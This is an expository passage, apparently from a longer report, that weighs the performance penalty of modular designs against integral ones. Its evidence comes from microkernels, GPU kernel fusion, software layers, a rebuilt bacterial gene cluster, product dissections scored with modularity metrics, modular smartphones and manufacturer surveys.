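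The separate microkernel also made some operations faster. When Härtig and colleagues rewrote the pipe, a standard channel for passing data between programs, to use L4 directly, its delay was 22 microseconds, compared with 29 on ordinary Linux. A simpler exchange took 5 microseconds, though some programs would need changes to use it.

### Separating the services: HongMeng

Huawei's HongMeng is a better test of many small modules. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it runs on tens of millions of routers, cars and phones. Its file system, memory manager, process manager and drivers can each run as a separate server.

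When every service was separate, a router sent about 600 messages a second and a phone sent about 41,000. On the phone, Huawei's engineers therefore had to reduce the number of messages as well as the overhead of each one.

One common source of messages was the page fault, which occurs when an app uses a page of memory that the system has not yet supplied. If the page comes from a file, the memory manager has to ask the file system for it. With the two services separate, each also kept its own record of which pages were in memory, and they had to keep those records consistent. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of merging the services in two steps:

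| | Processor cycles per page fault | Compared with Linux |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate services** | 7,092 | 107% more |
| **Merged, with separate records** | 5,290 | 54% more |
| **Merged, with shared records** | 3,785 | 10% more |
| **Linux** | 3,432 | – |

Replacing the messages with function calls removed about half of the excess, and sharing the records removed most of the rest. Merging also cut the two services' memory use from 190 to 120 megabytes. On phones, Huawei could reach its performance targets only by merging these services.

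For pages that don't come from a file, the engineers kept the boundary and redesigned the interface. Originally, the kernel had to query the memory manager every time it supplied a page, and a read took 1,851 nanoseconds, compared with 551 on Linux. In the new design, the memory manager gives the kernel a small stock of pages in advance, along with the range of addresses where it may use them. The kernel supplies a page immediately, and the memory manager updates its records later. A read now takes 456 nanoseconds, less than on Linux. The memory manager still decides which pages to provide, but it can't reverse a decision after handing a page over.

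HongMeng also takes about four times as long as Linux to create a copy of a running program in a standard test. Apps start 17% faster on HongMeng phones than on Linux phones, but Huawei also wrote its own scheduling rules, so this doesn't show that the modular structure made them faster.

Huawei chooses the boundaries to suit the product. In cars, where safety matters more than speed, all services stay separate. On phones, Huawei removes the boundary between the file system and the memory manager, so a fault in the file system can corrupt the memory manager, which has access to the apps' memory. Most other boundaries remain, and third-party drivers, which contain a great deal of untrusted code, stay in separate servers. A modularity rule could allow similar exemptions, although this one involves two of the most sensitive parts of the system.

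LionsOS, an operating system for devices such as aircraft and medical equipment, keeps its services separate. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) reports that it outperforms Linux on work that requires frequent switching between programs, where its developers would expect the largest penalty. They fix the system's components in advance and keep each one simple, which is much easier in a medical device than in a phone that must run any app. The result shows that a modular system can be fast for a narrow purpose, but not that it could do everything Linux does at the same speed.

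### Why separate GPU programs lose time

A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, has many small processors that work in parallel. A language model is a long series of operations, such as multiplying matrices, and software usually runs each one as a separate GPU program. This arrangement is modular because an engineer can replace the program for one operation without changing the others.

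The arrangement wastes time because each program reads its inputs from the GPU's main memory and writes its results back, even if the next program needs them immediately. The next program also normally waits until every processor has finished the previous one before it starts up and loads its own data. *MPK* (2025), which describes a system for combining these programs automatically, notes that a model may need hundreds or thousands of them for each step. Engineers reduce these losses by fusing several operations into one program.

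FlashAttention, published by Tri Dao and colleagues in 2022, is an early and very successful example. In attention, a language model calculates how much each word in a text should affect each of the others. For a text of *N* words, this requires a table of *N* × *N* scores. The standard method computes the table, converts each row into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to combine information about the words. Between steps, it writes a huge table to main memory and reads it back.

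FlashAttention processes the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory beside each processor. The difficulty is that the weights in a row depend on the whole row. The program therefore keeps the largest score so far, *m*, and a running total, *l*. When it reaches a new block with largest score *m*′ and total *l*′, it computes

*m*ₙₑᵥᵥ = max(*m*, *m*′) and *l*ₙₑᵥᵥ = e^(*m* − *m*ₙₑᵥᵥ) *l* + e^(*m*′ − *m*ₙₑᵥᵥ) *l*′,

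and rescales its partial result to match. The answer is the same as before, apart from rounding, but the program never has to store the full table. Nobody can now replace the step that computes the weights without rewriting the other steps too.

In one of Dao's tests, which used GPT-2, the fused program did more arithmetic than the standard one (75 billion operations instead of 67 billion) but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data instead of 40.3. The standard program, which runs the steps separately, took 41.7 milliseconds, 5.7 times as long as the fused program's 7.3. The fused program kept the same inputs and outputs for attention, so engineers could substitute it in existing models.

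### Whole models in one program

*Ada-MK* (2026) describes a progression from fusing neighbouring operations, to fusing all the steps of attention, to running an entire block of a model in one program, called a megakernel. In 2025, researchers at Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, fused an entire small Llama language model into one megakernel. According to *Fleet* (2026), their program used 78% of the GPU's memory bandwidth, and MPK ran between 1.0 and 1.7 times as fast as two widely used conventional systems. The systems compared differed in the code for the operations as well as in the boundaries between them, so the comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from fusion.

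Qiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding GPU Megakernels*, separated the two effects. They took the Hazy Research program apart and ran each operation as a separate program, using the original code. They also corrected a fault in the fused version. One processor could announce that its results were ready before the others were sure to see them, and a test of the same signalling method did produce out-of-date data. Compared with the corrected fused program, the separate programs performed as follows:

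| Separate programs | Time per step compared with the fused program |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary launch** | 98 microseconds longer (about 9%) |
| **Next program starts up early** | About the same |
| **Next program starts up and loads data early** | 61 microseconds shorter (5.7%) |

The early start uses a feature of recent NVIDIA GPUs that lets a program start preparing while the previous one is still running on other processors, as long as it waits for the results it needs. With this change to the interface, the separate programs ran faster than the single large program, because they also avoid the overhead of coordinating every task inside it. Qiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with another megakernel, and the separate programs came within 0.1% of its speed.

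The best set of separate programs took 3.4% longer than the original, faulty fused program, which was faster only because it left out a safeguard. A company that compared only speeds would have chosen the fused program.

The fused program's one advantage was that it could load data even earlier than the separate programs could. At one point it was using only 5 of its 13 reserved blocks of fast memory, so it could fill the others with data for the next operation. A separate program can't start until there is room for all of it. Qiang and colleagues suggest changing the hardware to let a program enter in stages, but nobody has yet tested whether this would work.

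The main tests used one small model answering one request at a time. Other tests covered programs that fuse a multiplication with the communication between eight GPUs. With the fused and separate versions tuned independently, fusion was more than 1% faster in 11 of 48 cases and more than 1% slower in 31. The fused version had to reserve some processors for communication, which often slowed the multiplication by more than the time saved by running the two at once.

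### Choosing where to fuse

A partly fused design can be faster than either extreme. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, compares different ways of dividing three AI models into GPU programs. One of them, a speech model, works in three stages: it prepares a request, generates codes for the sounds, and turns the codes into audio. With 64 requests at once, the first audio took 221.5 milliseconds with conventional programs, 61.0 with a single fused program, or megakernel, and 47.4 with one megakernel for each stage.

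The single megakernel was slower because all its stages had to use groups of 512 threads, while the separate version could use groups of 256 for one of them. The extra boundaries added almost no time. A version with two megakernels, identical to the single one except for a cut after the first stage, performed within 0.5% of it at every size tested.

Across 13 combinations of model and request count, the fastest design had between zero and four megakernels. For another speech model, four megakernels were fastest with up to 32 requests, but conventional programs were faster with 48 or 64. A program's starting time matters less when the program does more work, which is one reason to distrust any single figure for the penalty.

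Separate programs can still affect each other through the hardware they share. When Chatterjee and colleagues gave the sound generator 88 groups of threads instead of 80, it ran 2.2% faster alone. But when it ran beside the conventional audio program, the pair was 30.3% slower because the other program had lost those eight groups. Neither program's code had changed, so reviewing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

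The best choice also depends on the chip. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) suggests that megakernels may suit Apple's GPUs badly, because Apple's software already hides most of the delay between programs and lacks some of the controls a megakernel needs. The test behind this suggestion covered only one block of one model.

### Layers of software

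Programs usually run on several layers of other software, each of which saves the programmer from thinking about the layers below. In the slides for an MIT lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) lists modularity among the properties that programmers often value more than performance, and says that programmers can trade performance for these properties.

Charles Leiserson and colleagues show how high the price can be in *There's plenty of room at the Top* (2020). They wrote a program to multiply two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, then improved it step by step on the same computer:

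| Version | Time in seconds | Times faster than the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| **Python** | 25,552 | – |
| **Java** | 2,373 | 10.8 |
| **C** | 543 | 4.4 |
| **Work shared among 18 processor cores** | 69.8 | 7.8 |
| **Matrices divided into small blocks** | 3.80 | 18.4 |
| **Compiled for the processor's vector instructions** | 1.10 | 3.5 |
| **Vector instructions written by hand** | 0.41 | 2.7 |

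The last version is more than 60,000 times as fast as the first, but much of the improvement did not require bypassing any layers. Sharing the work among the cores and dividing the matrices into blocks made the program 143 times as fast, and it was still an ordinary C program that could run on other computers. The blocks helped because they fit in the processor's fast memory. The programmer had to know that this memory exists but did not have to control it directly.

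Moving from Python to C made the program 47 times faster and removed a layer, because Python interprets each instruction as the program runs, while a C compiler translates the program beforehand. The last two steps together made it about 9 times faster again, but tied it to processors with particular instructions. If these steps are counted as breaking layers, then breaking layers accounts for a factor of about 440, and better use of the existing layers for a factor of 143.

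The broken layers need not affect the rest of the software. Python programmers routinely call fast matrix routines written in other languages, whose integral code stays behind a simple interface. An inspector can also check the result without understanding the code. To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, the inspector can choose a random column of numbers *x* and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. This takes less than a thousandth of the arithmetic of the original multiplication, and an error is very unlikely to go unnoticed after a few repetitions.

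Small losses compound when layers are stacked. Leiserson and colleagues point out that two layers with an efficiency of 80% each have a combined efficiency of 64%. With 22 such layers, it falls below 1%. A rule requiring many small modules could therefore reduce efficiency much more than a test of any one boundary would suggest, at least if every operation had to pass through every module.

They advise looking for improvements inside large components, such as web browsers, databases and operating systems, which often have more than a million lines of code. One organisation controls the whole component, so it can redesign the internal boundaries without asking others to change their products. The component also has enough users to make the effort worthwhile. This is a good way to recover performance, but reviewers would have to treat a million-line module like the tyre, and test or replace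 it without fully understanding it.

### A gene cluster rebuilt from documented parts

The bacterium *Klebsiella oxytoca* can turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants use as a fertiliser. It does this with a cluster of 20 genes, about 23,500 letters of DNA long. The natural cluster is highly integral because the same stretch of DNA can code for part of one protein and affect how much of another the cell makes. Biologists had not identified all of these effects.

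Karsten Temme, Dehua Zhao and Christopher Voigt rebuilt the cluster in 2012 to make the function of every part explicit. They removed the natural controls and four genes that the process did not strictly need. They rewrote the remaining 16 genes with different DNA that codes for the same proteins, to erase any hidden controls. They then added standard, documented parts to switch the genes on and off and set how much of each protein the cell would make.

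The rebuilt cluster worked, but it had only 7.4% of the natural cluster's activity. Its parts were well documented, yet nobody knew the best amount of each protein or the best arrangement of the genes.

Michael Smanski and colleagues used the rebuilt gene cluster's modular structure to improve it in 2014. They changed the control parts and the order, direction and grouping of the genes, using the results of each round to design the next. They built 384 variants of sections of the cluster and 122 variants of the whole. The best complete version reached 57% of the natural cluster's activity, nearly eight times as much as the first version. They could not have made many of these rearrangements in the natural cluster, where moving one gene might have disrupted the controls of another.

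It is hard to say whether modularity caused the remaining 43% loss. A search of 122 complete clusters is tiny compared with the natural cluster's evolution, so a better modular version may well exist. But the bacterium evolved to survive, not to produce as much ammonia as possible. An integral cluster designed to maximize ammonia production might outperform the natural one, in which case the true penalty could be more than 43%.

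### How much of the penalty comes from modularity

The table below compares the first modular version in each case with a later one, measured against the integral version.

| | First version | Later version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linux on a microkernel, throughput** | 38% lower | 5% lower | Faster messages |
| **HongMeng, time to supply a page not from a file** | 236% longer | 17% shorter | Decisions made in advance |
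| **HongMeng, time to supply a page from a file** | 107% longer | 10% longer | Two modules merged |
| **Small language model, time per step** | 9% longer | 5.7% shorter | Programs start and load early |
| **Nitrogen-fixing genes, activity** | 93% lower | 43% lower | Search of about 500 variants |

In three of the five cases, better interfaces removed most or all of the penalty while keeping the boundaries in place, so most of the original loss in those cases came from a poorly designed modular version. With the HongMeng file pages, engineers recovered the performance by removing a boundary. FlashAttention also required removing one, because starting the separate programs faster would not have avoided writing the large table to main memory and reading it back.

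In both of these exceptions, the modules on either side of the boundary needed the same large and constantly changing body of data. Where modules exchange only short requests, or can do their preparation in advance, the performance penalty of a good interface is much smaller. To judge whether a claim that some design cannot be modular is plausible, a reviewer could measure how much data passes across the proposed boundary compared with the work done on each side.

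The later figures are not reliable estimates of the smallest possible penalty. After the first comparison, researchers kept improving the modular versions but often left the integral versions unchanged. Several also had an interest in showing that modular systems could be fast, and Härtig and colleagues were open about this. More work on the integral versions might widen some of the gaps again.

Four of the five cases also concern software, where a better interface adds no weight or volume. A bolted joint between two fuel tanks does add weight, and the improvements in message passing that help software can't make it 20 times lighter. The gene cluster is the only physical product among the five, and its best modular version still falls well short of the original.

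People may not adopt the modular version even when its performance penalty is small. MIT notes that microkernels never became popular for general computing, although L4 had resolved the concerns about speed, because there was no compelling reason to switch from systems such as Linux.

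## Comparisons of finished products and surveys of manufacturers

Few manufacturers will build both a modular and an integral version of the same machine, so researchers mostly compare products already on sale or survey the firms that make them. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. In the comparisons, products with tight limits on size and weight tend to be more integral, but in the surveys, manufacturers that rely on modular designs report better results than those that don't.

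### Two phones and two computers

Hölttä, Suh and de Weck (2005), in *Tradeoff Between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products*, took apart a desk phone and a cell phone, then a desktop computer and a laptop. They expected limits on mass, volume and power to push designers towards integral designs, which would make the portable product in each pair the more integral one. The phones dated from 1996 and 1998. The researchers chose an old cell phone because it had no features that the desk phone lacked. The computers were Dells from 1999 and 2000.

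They drew up a design structure matrix for each product, marking where two components touched or where one passed power or information to the other. They then applied three measures of modularity.

The simplest is the number of functions per component, which is 1 in Ulrich's ideal modular product and higher in integral ones.

The second, by Guo and Gershenson, requires an analyst to group the components into modules. For each module, the analyst calculates the share of possible internal connections that exist and the share of possible connections to the rest of the product that exist. The score is the average of the first share minus the average of the second, so a product scores close to 1 if its modules are densely connected inside and almost isolated from one another. The drawback is that two analysts may group the components differently and get different scores.

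Hölttä and colleagues devised the third measure, the singular value modularity index, partly to avoid this problem.

### How the singular value index works

Any matrix is the sum of a set of simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. If one or two strong patterns reproduce most of a design structure matrix, a few highly connected components dominate the product. If it takes many patterns of gradually declining strength, the connections are spread more evenly. The index measures how suddenly the strengths drop. For *N* components with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_N, it is

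SMI = 1 − (1/(*N*σ₁)) Σ σᵢ(σᵢ − σᵢ₊₁),

where the sum runs from *i* = 1 to *N* − 1. A higher figure means a more modular product.

Hölttä and colleagues illustrate it with seven components in three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Connected pairs | Singular values | Sum in the formula | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Every component connects to every other** | 21 | 6, then six of 1 | 30 | 1 − 30/42 = 0.29 |
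| **Six components connect to a central hub** | 6 | 2.45, 2.45, then five of 0 | 6 | 1 − 6/17.1 = 0.65 |
| **Components form a chain** | 6 | 1.85, 1.85, 1.41, 1.41, 0.77, 0.77, 0 | 2.30 | 1 − 2.30/12.9 = 0.82 |

In the fully connected product, only the drop from 6 to 1 contributes, so the sum is 6 × (6 − 1) = 30. In the hub design, the only drop is from 2.45 to 0, so the sum is 2.45² = 6. The chain has three smaller drops.

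The hub and the chain have the same number of connections, so their scores differ only because of the pattern. It isn't obvious that the chain should score higher. Ulrich counts a hub design, the computer with expansion cards, as one of his three types of modular architecture. A card on the hub has one neighbour, while a part in the middle of the chain has two, so the card should be easier to replace, although the hub itself is difficult to replace.

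Like propagation cost, the index depends on the number of components. For a pure hub design with *N* components, the formula reduces to 1 − √(*N* − 1)/*N*, which gives 0.65 for 7 components, 0.75 for 15 and 0.78 for 20.

### What the dissections found

On all three measures, the portable product was the more integral one in both pairs:

| | Singular value index | Functions per component | Guo and Gershenson's score |
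|---|---|---|---|
| **Desk phone** | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.59 |
| **Cell phone** | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.57 |
| **Desktop computer** | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.68 |
| **Laptop** | 0.83 | 6.00 | 0.55 |

The cell phone and the laptop were still far from fully connected. Each resembled a hub design, with one component connected to almost everything else. In the phone this was the upper half of the case, and in the laptop it was the motherboard.

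Guo and Gershenson's score is nearly the same for the two phones, but its two halves differ. The cell phone had 25% of the possible connections between modules, and the desk phone had 13%. The cell phone's modules were also denser inside, which almost cancelled out this difference in the score. The two computers' modules were about equally dense inside, so nearly the whole gap in their scores came from connections between modules, at 15% for the laptop and 3% for the desktop. Connections between modules matter most to a reviewer because the jet engine teams tended to miss them.

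The gap of 0.04 between the desktop and the laptop on the singular value index is less convincing. The desktop's matrix has roughly 20 components and the laptop's roughly 15, and in a pure hub design that difference alone would account for 0.03 of the gap. The phones' gap of 0.09 is harder to explain by matrix size.

In the two pairs of products the study compared, the product with tight limits on size, weight and power had the more integral design. Although the study's title refers to performance, it does not measure how much performance a modular laptop would lose, because nobody built one to the same specification. The products in each pair were also not quite equivalent, since a laptop has to run on a battery as well. Hölttä and colleagues assume that the manufacturers chose well when they conclude that an integral design better suits products with such limits.

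One performance estimate comes from Boeing, which compared its proposed blended wing body with an early version of the Airbus A380. In an ordinary airliner, the wings provide lift, a tube holds the passengers and the tail provides control. The blended wing body has one broad body that contributes to all three. Boeing estimated that it would burn 32% less fuel per seat than the A380, with each aircraft carrying about 480 passengers up to 8,700 nautical miles (16,000 km). However, Boeing was comparing designs on paper, one of them its own, and the figure reflects every difference between the two aircraft, not just their modularity.

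### Whether modular products have to be larger

Celona, Embry-Pelrine and Hölttä-Otto (2007), in *Are Modular Products Larger Than Integral Products?*, measured how much of its own volume each product used, which is closer to a measure of performance. They examined the same phones and computers, a Walkman and a boom box, and two CD players, one portable and one for a home stereo.

The researchers measured the outside volume of each small, awkwardly shaped product by sealing it in a plastic bag, lowering it into a full container of water and measuring the overflow. To measure the empty space inside, they filled it with children's modelling clay, pressed the cover shut to squeeze out the excess, and measured the volume of the clay that remained. They measured the larger products and their parts mainly with a tape measure.

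| | Share of volume used | Guo and Gershenson's score | Functions per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Desktop computer** | 0.18 | 0.68 | 4.43 |
| **Laptop** | 0.90 | 0.55 | 6.00 |
| **Stereo CD player** | 0.19 | 0.43 | 1.21 |
| **Portable CD player** | 0.76 | 0.42 | 1.87 |
| **Boom box** | 0.33 | 0.20 | 2.22 |
| **Walkman** | 0.63 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| **Desk phone** | 0.61 | 0.59 | 4.07 |
| **Cell phone** | 0.90 | 0.57 | 4.67 |

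In most pairs, the larger product was the more modular one, and in every pair it had more empty space. The researchers concluded that modular products need not be larger than integral ones, because the extra volume was mostly air that the product did not need. In a desktop computer with a 40-litre case, for example, the parts would take up only 7.2 litres, and they would fit in 8 litres if packed as tightly as the laptop's.

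Modularity probably doesn't explain the whole difference in size. The stereo CD player is the clearest example. Celona and colleagues point out that its case has to match the rest of the stereo system, and that a much thinner player could connect to the amplifier in the same way.

The argument is weaker for the desktop computer, because some of its empty space leaves room for a longer graphics card or a second disk and lets air reach the hot parts. Removing that space would recreate the tight fit of the wheel well. Celona and colleagues did not test whether a modular product's parts would remain easy to replace if it were repacked. Their measure also counts connectors and brackets as used space, so it can't show how much room the interfaces take up.

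Manufacturers had little reason to make desktop computers compact, so the sizes of products on sale probably overstate how much volume modularity adds. A modular computer designed to save space would fall somewhere between 8 and 40 litres.

### Whether the measures agree

The Walkman was more modular than the boom box when measured by functions per component, but more integral when measured by Guo and Gershenson's score. Celona and colleagues suggest that counting functions per component works only if both products have the same number of functions. The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides each product into functions and parts.

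The contradictions are larger when products from different pairs are compared. The Walkman has less than a third as many functions per component as the laptop, which should make it far more modular, but its Guo and Gershenson score is also less than a third of the laptop's, which should make it far more integral.

Later tests suggest that this was not limited to a few old products. When researchers applied eight measures of modularity to 24 idealised architectures, most gave inconsistent results, especially for designs with a hub or with loosely connected modules. This is partly because one number has to represent several properties. *Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems* therefore pairs the singular value index with density, the share of possible connections that exist. The seven-part hub and chain have different indices but the same density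 of 12/42, or 0.29. Across 15 real products and systems, density typically ranged from 0.05 to 0.4, while the index ranged from 0.05 to 0.95.

*Modularisation Metrics* (Lennartsson, Raudberget and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the gap between research on modularity and industrial practice to shortcomings in measurement. The same shortcomings would make a minimum score a problematic rule, because whether a design passed could depend on which measure the regulator picked, and a design generator could raise a design's score without making anything easier to inspect. For instance, attaching 13 more small parts to a seven-part hub design raises the singular value index from 0.65 to 0.78. A rule that named the parts people must be able to remove and test would be harder to satisfy without making the design easier to inspect.

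### Extra parts in modular smartphones

Researchers have counted the parts in smartphones that are there only to make them modular. Fairphone, a Dutch company, sells phones that owners can take apart and repair themselves. Engineers at Fraunhofer IZM, a German electronics research institute, have assessed the total environmental impact of several of these phones, from raw materials onwards. This impact shows how much extra material a modular design needs, although it isn't performance in the usual sense.

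In a conference paper, Schischke, Proske and colleagues argue that modularity inevitably requires some extra material, since modules need their own housings, as well as connectors that fit many kinds of module. Some modular phones also have to be larger, to leave room for the biggest combination of modules an owner might choose and for parts that do not exist yet.

The Fairphone 2, from 2015, had gold-coated, spring-loaded connectors that could withstand rough handling by its owner. It also needed extra circuit board for the contacts and housings for the modules. Schischke, Proske and colleagues (2022), in *The "Environmental Activation Energy" of Modularity and Conditions for an Environmental Payback*, give these parts' share of the impact of making the phone:

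| Kind of impact | Share due to modularity |
|---|---|
| **Global warming** | 2.2% |
| **Human toxicity** | 3.4% |
| **Toxicity to ecosystems** | 5.3% |
| **Use of fossil resources** | 5.7% |
| **Use of minerals and metals** | 12.9% |

The penalty from the same connectors and housings is thus six times as large on one measure as on another, probably because gold is scarce but the phone contains very little of it. An earlier review by the same group, *Impact of modularity as a circular design strategy on materials use* (Schischke, Proske and colleagues, 2019), put the life-cycle impact of a modular smartphone roughly 10% above that of a conventional one.

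As with the microkernels, a better interface reduced the penalty. The Fairphone 3, from 2019, has small press-fit connectors with less gold and a smaller contact area. Fraunhofer IZM's *Life Cycle Assessment of the Fairphone 3* describes the "modularity overhead" as much smaller than before, partly because conventional phones contain the same connectors. One small drawback was that some modules were now too far apart to connect directly and needed flexible circuits.

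Schischke and colleagues found that modularity adds more impact when ordinary users handle the modules than when only technicians do, because technicians don't need such robust connectors. This suggests that a modularity rule meant for inspectors could carry a smaller penalty than one meant for the public. Rules on removable phone batteries should also add less impact than full modularity would, because they require only one boundary between modules.

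The group's other example is a professional voice recorder. A version with replaceable modules had a carbon footprint 12% higher than the ordinary model over a single period of use. Engineers then went further and split its circuit board into a backbone and three plug-in modules, which raised the footprint of the board, excluding its components, from 1.01 to 1.67 kg of CO₂, or 65%. A simpler backbone could have reduced this to 1.57 kg. They could not shrink the backbone, even though many components had moved onto the modules, because it had to fit the existing handset.

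### When longer use makes up for the extra parts

Keeping a modular device longer can offset its extra impact. The Fairphone 2's modular parts added 0.77 kg of CO₂ to about 34.4 kg. If the owner would otherwise have kept the phone for three years, and repairs required no new parts, another 25 days of use would offset the extra emissions, but it would take over five months to offset the extra minerals and metals. The voice recorder's footprint per period of use fell 21% below the ordinary model's when a second user took it over, and 35% below with a third, even with repairs and a new shell and battery included.

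According to Fairphone (2022), Fraunhofer IZM projected that keeping a Fairphone 4 for five years instead of three would reduce its annual carbon footprint by 31%, and that keeping it for seven years, with two new batteries, would reduce it by 44%. But keeping any phone for longer would have a similar effect, so the reduction can be attributed to modularity only if it leads people to repair phones they would otherwise have replaced. Schischke and colleagues warn that modularity may instead lead some owners to buy new modules more often to keep up with the latest technology. Fairphone has a commercial interest in the results and commissioned at least the most recent assessment, Fraunhofer IZM's *Life Cycle Assessment of The Fairphone (Gen. 6)* (2025).

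The more serious limitation for estimating the modularity penalty is that the Fairphone 2 figures count only the extra parts in an existing modular phone. They omit other gains an integral design might bring. If the designers had been free to glue the battery to the case and use the case to stiffen the screen, they might have made the whole phone thinner and saved material in parts that the assessment did not count as modular. The true penalty may therefore be larger than the share attributed to the connectors and housings.

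Comparing two separate products would capture those gains, but also other differences between the products. Schischke and colleagues give the example of a repairable tablet that is much bulkier than an iPad. The tablet also has a wooden case, a serial port and a full-sized network socket, all of which take up space, so its bulk is weak evidence of how much room modularity requires.

### Why firms design their own components

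What firms are willing to pay for also indicates the value of integration. *Holistic Customer Requirements and the Design-Select Decision* (Ulrich and Ellison, 1999) examines when firms design new components for a product and when they select existing ones, from a supplier's catalogue or from their own other products. Selecting components requires less investment, exploits economies of scale and lets the firm concentrate on what it does best. Designing new ones can make the product smaller and lighter, lower its unit cost, and improve its performance on what Ulrich and Ellison call holistic requirements, which are much like the global measures in Ulrich's earlier paper.

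Suppose a manufacturer of cordless drills can buy a standard motor or spend $300,000 designing its own. The custom motor saves $1 per drill and makes the drill lighter, and customers will pay $2 more for a lighter drill. The design pays for itself after 100,000 drills. If customers didn't care about weight, it would take 300,000.

Ulrich and Ellison derived four hypotheses from this reasoning and found substantial support for them across 225 products. Their results suggest that firms find standard components inadequate when requirements depend on the whole product, and are better evidence for this than a comparison of two pairs of devices.

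But a new component isn't necessarily integral. The drill's motor might have a single function and connect through an ordinary shaft and two wires, and any inspector could then remove and test it. A firm may also design its own component purely to save money, since lower unit costs are one of the three benefits. The study is therefore about a choice related to modularity, and it doesn't establish how much performance the firms gained.

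The choice between standard and new components also affects the part of the safety case that relies on replacement, which works best if trusted suppliers already make a part that fits. If a design generator made new components almost free to design, one of the main reasons for selecting standard ones would disappear. A rule might then have to require standard components explicitly, even in designs that are otherwise modular.

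### What manufacturers report

Surveys of manufacturers are much more favourable to modularity. Jacobs, Vickery and Droge (2007), in *The Effects of Product Modularity on Competitive Performance*, surveyed the automotive sector and found that modular products were associated with better cost, quality, flexibility and cycle time. They also tested whether modularity worked by encouraging integration, by which they meant closer cooperation in areas such as manufacturing, not integral product design. Integration explained part of the benefit, particularly for cost and flexibility, but modularity was also directly associated with all four results. They concluded that a firm could improve several kinds of performance at once.

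*Modularization, inter-functional integration and operational performance* (Boer and Boer, 2014) found a similar pattern in a survey of 599 factories, mostly in Europe and Asia, that made products such as machinery, electronics and vehicles. The respondents, generally manufacturing managers, rated their factory's use of modularisation from 1 to 5, and the factory's performance relative to its main competitors from "much lower" to "much higher".

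| | Association with modularisation | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality and delivery** | 0.34 | 11.8% |
| **Flexibility** | 0.26 | 7.0% |
| **Cost and speed** | 0.21 | 4.5% |

The first figure means that a factory one standard deviation above average on modularisation tended to be 0.34 standard deviations above average on quality and delivery. The associations are consistently positive but leave most of the differences between factories unexplained. Boer and Boer did not adjust for firm size, industry or production process. They note that other researchers' surveys found benefits on some measures of performance but not others.

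There are good reasons to doubt that modular products caused all of the improvement. The same manager rated both modularisation and results, so an optimistic manager would tend to rate both highly. Well-run factories may also adopt many good practices together. When Boer and Boer took account of how closely design and manufacturing worked together, the association between modularisation and quality and delivery fell from 0.34 to 0.13. They take this to mean that modularisation encourages cooperation, which then improves quality, but competent management might instead produce modularisation, cooperation and quality.

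The survey also measured modularity very broadly, with a single question covering modularisation, standardisation, shared platforms, and designing products for easy manufacture and assembly. As Boer and Boer explain, designing for easy assembly involves reducing the number of parts. A firm that merged ten parts into one could therefore report a high level of modularisation, although Hölttä and colleagues would call the product more integral because it has more functions per component. Boer and Boer did check the question against a longer set that some respondents answered, and judged it a good substitute.

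### Why the evidence seems to conflict

The surveys and the dissections mostly measure different kinds of performance. The 14 outcomes in Boer and Boer's survey include unit cost, delivery speed, customer service and the ability to vary production. None is weight, size or power consumption, though there is a general question about product quality and reliability. A manufacturer can truthfully report lower costs and faster deliveries while selling a product 5% heavier than it could be. Boer and Boer accept that modular products themselves may perform worse.

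Windheim, Hackl and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Impacts of Modular Product Architectures on the Firm*, complain that statistical models based on surveys contain no information about how the products are built. They followed a project at the power tool company Hilti for eleven months to trace the effects of one design decision, whether to reuse a similar tool's electronics module in a new power tool or adapt it. Adapting it would have lengthened development by about 10–20% and required more investment in production, while the cost of making each tool would have been about the same. The savings from reuse are the kind of advantage that managers report in surveys. They concern getting a tool to market, and the study doesn't report which electronics would have made the better tool.

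Dissecting a product shows the structure of a design the manufacturer chose to sell, and a survey records how well a firm believes it is doing with the designs it chose. Neither method compares the best modular product with the best integral one, because both leave out the designs that firms rejected, which are the ones a rule requiring modularity would force some firms to adopt.

Suppose five manufacturers would each gain 5% in value from a modular design, through faster development and cheaper parts, but would lose 0, 1, 2, 10 and 30% through worse product performance. The first three choose modular designs and gain 5, 4 and 3% overall. The other two choose integral designs. An accurate survey would show that modularity benefited the firms that used it by an average of 4%, and an accurate dissection would show that the products that would lose the most performance from modularity were integral.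 A rule requiring modular designs would change nothing for the first three firms, but would leave the other two 5% and 25% worse off.

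## Industries that moved between modular and integral designs

Manufacturers in several industries have switched from modular to integral designs, or the reverse, while selling to much the same buyers. These switches show both kinds of design competing over time, whereas a survey or a dissection covers only one moment. The switches suggest that integral designs tend to win when buyers want more performance than they can get, although the winners usually had other advantages too.

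### The performance-shortfall hypothesis

Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman (2002) offered a general explanation in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability*. They argued that vertically integrated firms, which make their own components, have the greatest advantage where products fall short of what customers need. Where products do more than customers need, making everything in-house tends to be a disadvantage, and specialised firms that each supply one part take over. Both kinds of firm can survive in one industry, with the integrated ones serving its most demanding customers.

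If engineers trying to raise a product's performance can't design one part without knowing how the neighbouring part is being designed, a single organisation has to develop both. The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory*, a later statement of the idea, uses desktop computers as its example. In the 1980s, Apple designed the whole machine, and its computers crashed less often than those assembled from other firms' parts. By the 1990s, machines running Windows worked well enough for most people, who then preferred them for their lower prices and wider choice.

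Under this hypothesis, the performance penalty of modularity is decisive when it leaves a product short of what buyers need. Suppose office workers need a laptop that runs for 10 hours on one charge. If the best integral laptop runs for 10 hours and the best modular one for 9, the modular laptop's 10% penalty is decisive. A few years later, when the figures are 20 and 18 hours, the penalty is still 10%, but both laptops last longer than workers need. Few buyers then mind the difference, and they choose on price or ease of repair.

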